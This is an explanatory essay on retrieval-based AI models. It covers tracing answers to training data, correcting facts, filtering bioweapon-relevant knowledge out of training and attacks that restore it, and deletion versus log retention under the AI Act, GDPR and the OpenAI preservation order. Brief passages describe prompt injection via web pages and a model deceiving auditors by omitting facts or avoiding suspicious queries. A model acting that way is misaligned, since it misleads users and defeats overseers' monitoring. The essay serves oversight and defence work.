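An auditor can get better evidence by changing the record. Suppose the company replaces "lymphoma" with "asthma" in a test copy of the store and asks the model about Ines again. If the answer changes to asthma, it came from the store. If it is still lymphoma, it probably came from the weights. Limited memory models should do well on this test because they learn to copy the values they look up.

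### Tracing an answer back to the training data

For an answer that came from the weights, an auditor can only search the training data for its source.

The simplest way to link a model's answer to its training data is to look for matching text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of training text behind one of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. Its index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so software can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. The tool keeps the longest and rarest matches and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

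*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates this with a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, in which the matches include phrases about her birthplace and her 1988 Eurovision win. A match in an answer about Ines could lead an auditor to the newspaper article. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer or even supports it. They also acknowledge that the tool could make personal information in the training data easier to find.

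Paraphrasing defeats this kind of search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The new names broke matches into short fragments that many documents share, and for longer snippets the true source no longer ranked first. Similarly, a search for the newspaper's wording could miss a model's output if it said "she had a cancer of the lymphatic system".

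Influence functions aim to measure cause instead. They estimate how the model's prediction of an answer *a* would change if the developer had trained it without a document *z*:

*I*(*z*, *a*) = ∇*L*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) lists how the loss on the document responds to a tiny change in each weight, and ∇*L*(*a*) does the same for the answer. *H* describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. The score is high if learning the document changes the weights in a way that also makes the answer more likely. For a large language model, *H* is too big to calculate, so researchers use approximations.

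Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether the scores pick out the right text. They trained small models with and without the sentences that linked two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, and selected the facts that only the model trained with those sentences had learned. They then looked at the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact. With the best of three approximations, both names appeared in 35% of those sentences in one collection of text and 26% in Wikipedia. Most of the other Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one name. For Ines, such a list might consist mainly of sentences from her school's staff page and from articles about other people's lymphoma.

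Those models were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Larger models have not done much better in the work that Sindlinger and colleagues review. In one test on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

The experiment also suggests that erasing facts by removing training text is difficult. The full Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts in the test, and only 261 of these disappeared when the researchers removed the sentences linking the names. The model trained on the remaining text must have learned the rest from sentences the filter missed, or inferred them from other text. Even a perfect tracing tool might therefore find no single document whose removal would remove a fact from a model.

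A retrieval log avoids all this guesswork, but only for facts that the model really took from the store.

### Correcting a fact

Suppose the store records that Ines is still being treated for lymphoma. The company can correct that one record, and every later answer that draws on it should change. But if the model's weights contain the old version, its answers could draw on either the weights or the corrected record.

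Recent models usually follow the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested several models on 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film, each paired with a sentence that contradicted the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These figures dropped to 85.1% and 84.0% when the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. Models also followed the sentence less often when it contradicted a well-known fact. That favours Ines, because a model is unlikely to have learned a local news story as firmly as who directed *The Dark Knight*.

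In other tests, models kept their own answers much more often when a passage contradicted them. In Or's *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026), GPT-4o mini did so in 47.1% of conflicts and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 42.5%. These are older models, and the test changed only the answer in each passage. Jeripity Venkata argues that such passages are less convincing to models because the rest of the text still fits the original answer. The company should therefore rewrite Ines's whole entry, since changing one word would leave a text that still describes her chemotherapy as under way.

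Telling the model to trust the document does not fully solve the problem either. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) instructed models to answer only from a supplied passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its learned knowledge with an implausible claim than when the passage agreed with that knowledge.

Facts that change over time cause particular trouble. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), whether a fact is liable to change predicts a model's resistance to supplied text better than the fact's popularity does. Whether someone is still ill is one such fact, and facts of this kind are the ones that most often need correcting.

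A model whose weights contain few facts would have less stored knowledge that could conflict with the text it is given. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained to learn very little about named people, places and organisations. They could answer almost no factual questions from memory, but they used supplied text better than ordinary models did and more reliably declined to answer when the evidence was incomplete. This is the best argument for separating knowledge from the weights as a way to make corrections last.

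The drawback is that a model relying on its store also repeats the store's mistakes. The contradicting sentences in Jeripity Venkata's test were false, and the models repeated them almost every time. Sun and colleagues found that a plausible passage contradicting GPT-5.2's own knowledge cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%, even though they had told it to rely on that knowledge.

Someone may also plant false claims on a web page that a model retrieves, or write instructions there to manipulate any model that reads them. A store that the company curates is safer than the open web, but the company still has to control who can add or change records. It also needs a history of those changes, so that an auditor can find out when a false record was added and which answers used it.

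### Restricting dangerous knowledge

AI safety researchers would like to limit who can use knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, much as a clinic can limit which employees see which documents in its store. Such limits work only if the model has not already learned that knowledge in training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a developer can keep such knowledge out of the weights by filtering the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The filter worked in two stages:

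1. Software checked every document against a list of technical terms and flagged those that contained at least two.
2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and decided which were harmless enough to keep.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training run. Another version used the classifier only for the final 50 billion tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

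The researchers tested the models with harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. On a version of the test that stops models from guessing by comparing the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably decline.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after the original training, as RMU does. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the same training had no effect on the filtered models.

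This resistance has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can run it that long can probably run it longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training text, since the dataset they used, with related datasets and tests, had cost more than $200,000 to produce. Their models were also far less capable than leading ones and were not trained as chat assistants.

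Another of their tests matters most for a model with a store. They wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models each question along with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, because they could read and use facts they had not learned, as they would any other text. Circuit breaking made models much worse at this, so it complements filtering. However, no combination of the two withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

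A model built to look things up is especially good at using whatever text it receives, so filtering knowledge out of its weights protects against misuse only as long as somebody controls what it can retrieve. A developer that hosts both the model and the store can control this, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to databases of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications). If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can connect the model to their own collection of papers. Web search creates a similar problem, although people who can find a paper that way could also read it without the model.

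*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. The developer could make the capable model by training the filtered one on the missing material. Selective gradient masking would do something similar by putting that knowledge in weights that the developer can remove. A restricted store is more flexible than either, because the developer needs only one model and can withdraw a single user's access at any time.

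A censor can use the same control. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that simple keyword filters can remove particular facts or historical events from training data. A deletable store would make such removal even easier. Erasure requests carry a smaller version of this risk, as when a politician wants an old scandal removed. Outsiders can check for such abuse only if the operator records what it deleted and why, and that record may have to name the people who asked to be forgotten.

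### Goals and reasoning are not in the store

Removing facts from a model does not remove its tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with studies of models trained on data filtered for toxic text, which were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. A model does not need precise knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

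This limits what an auditor can learn from a store. If the assistant tells the landlord about Ines's illness, the log shows that the model retrieved the newspaper article, but not why it mentioned the illness or whether it would have kept quiet if it had recognised the question as a test. The model could also deceive the landlord using only true records, by reporting the cancer and leaving out that Ines recovered years ago. Two models with the same store could produce identical logs while pursuing different goals.

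Reasoning also stays in the weights, so a model can still infer Ines's illness from records that don't mention it. An auditor could inspect each of those records and find nothing wrong.

An auditor can still learn something from the queries themselves. If a user asks when the school opens and the model looks up a teacher's medical history, the auditor can see that something has gone wrong without interpreting the model's weights. This would help catch careless models, but a model that set out to deceive its overseers could presumably learn to avoid suspicious queries.

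### Logs can outlast the record

Suppose the company deletes Ines's record on 1 March. The log for 10 February still contains the landlord's question, the article the software retrieved and the answer that mentioned lymphoma. The log is personal data about both Ines and the landlord, so a request to erase everything about her illness would cover it. But if she wants to prove that the landlord turned her down because of her medical history, the log may be her best evidence. An authority investigating how many other people's diagnoses the assistant had revealed would also need the logs.

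Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A general chat assistant is not automatically high-risk, but a tool that a school used to rank Ines against other job applicants would be.

These duties do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments now in force moved the start date for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers.

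Once the duties apply, a company can refuse to erase a log that the AI Act requires it to keep, because the GDPR makes an exception for legal obligations. The exception covers only what the obligation requires, so it would not let the company keep the article in its retrieval store or use the log to train its next model.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A US lawsuit showed how far the need for evidence can override deletion. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they suspected that chats users had deleted contained evidence for their case. In January 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats of people who had requested deletion. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

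By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would take such steps. Wang's order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) directed the company to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user asked for their deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered its free service and most paid subscriptions. It did not cover the versions for large organisations and universities, or business customers whose contracts ruled out any retention. OpenAI challenged the order as an overreach.

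OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement described in MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

For more than four months, someone in Europe could press "delete" on a chat and OpenAI would still keep it. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member-state law, so a US court order does not qualify. OpenAI could have invoked the separate exception for legal claims, but it would have struggled to argue that it needed every deleted conversation for that purpose.

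Wang's question in January suggests that a company already able to separate and pseudonymise its logs can offer a court a narrower option than keeping them all.

### Keeping enough to investigate

A provider can reduce the conflict by keeping less information and deleting it sooner. It might store full conversations for 30 days and then, for another five months, only a list of which records the software retrieved and when. An investigator could still see patterns, such as an assistant fetching health records far too often, without reading what anyone had typed.

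Pseudonymised logs go further by replacing the landlord's name with a code and the article about Ines with a record number. Once the company deletes her record, that number no longer retrieves anything, so the log no longer reveals any mention of lymphoma. Unfortunately, an investigator can then no longer tell what the landlord saw.

A fingerprint of the deleted text would help with that. The company could run the retrieved passage through a formula that combines it with a secret key to produce a short code, and keep only the code. If Ines later supplied the same passage, the company could recalculate the code and compare the two. Without the key, anyone with the log could work out a one-word record, such as the name of an illness, by running a list of common illnesses through the formula until one matched. The log would still be personal data for the company as long as the company could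 link the codes to people, so the log would need a deletion date too.

Access rules protect the records that remain. OpenAI stored the chats it had to preserve in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations. A provider could store retrieval logs the same way and record each time someone opens them. Keeping no logs, as OpenAI does for some business customers, protects privacy best but leaves auditors with nothing to examine.

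Article 18 of the GDPR also gives Ines an alternative to erasure. She can ask the company to keep data that it no longer needs but that she needs for a legal claim, and to stop using the data for most other purposes. The company could then delete the article from its store straight away and keep the log entry from 10 February for her case against the landlord. But she would have to ask before the company deleted its logs, and she might not find out about the conversation in time.
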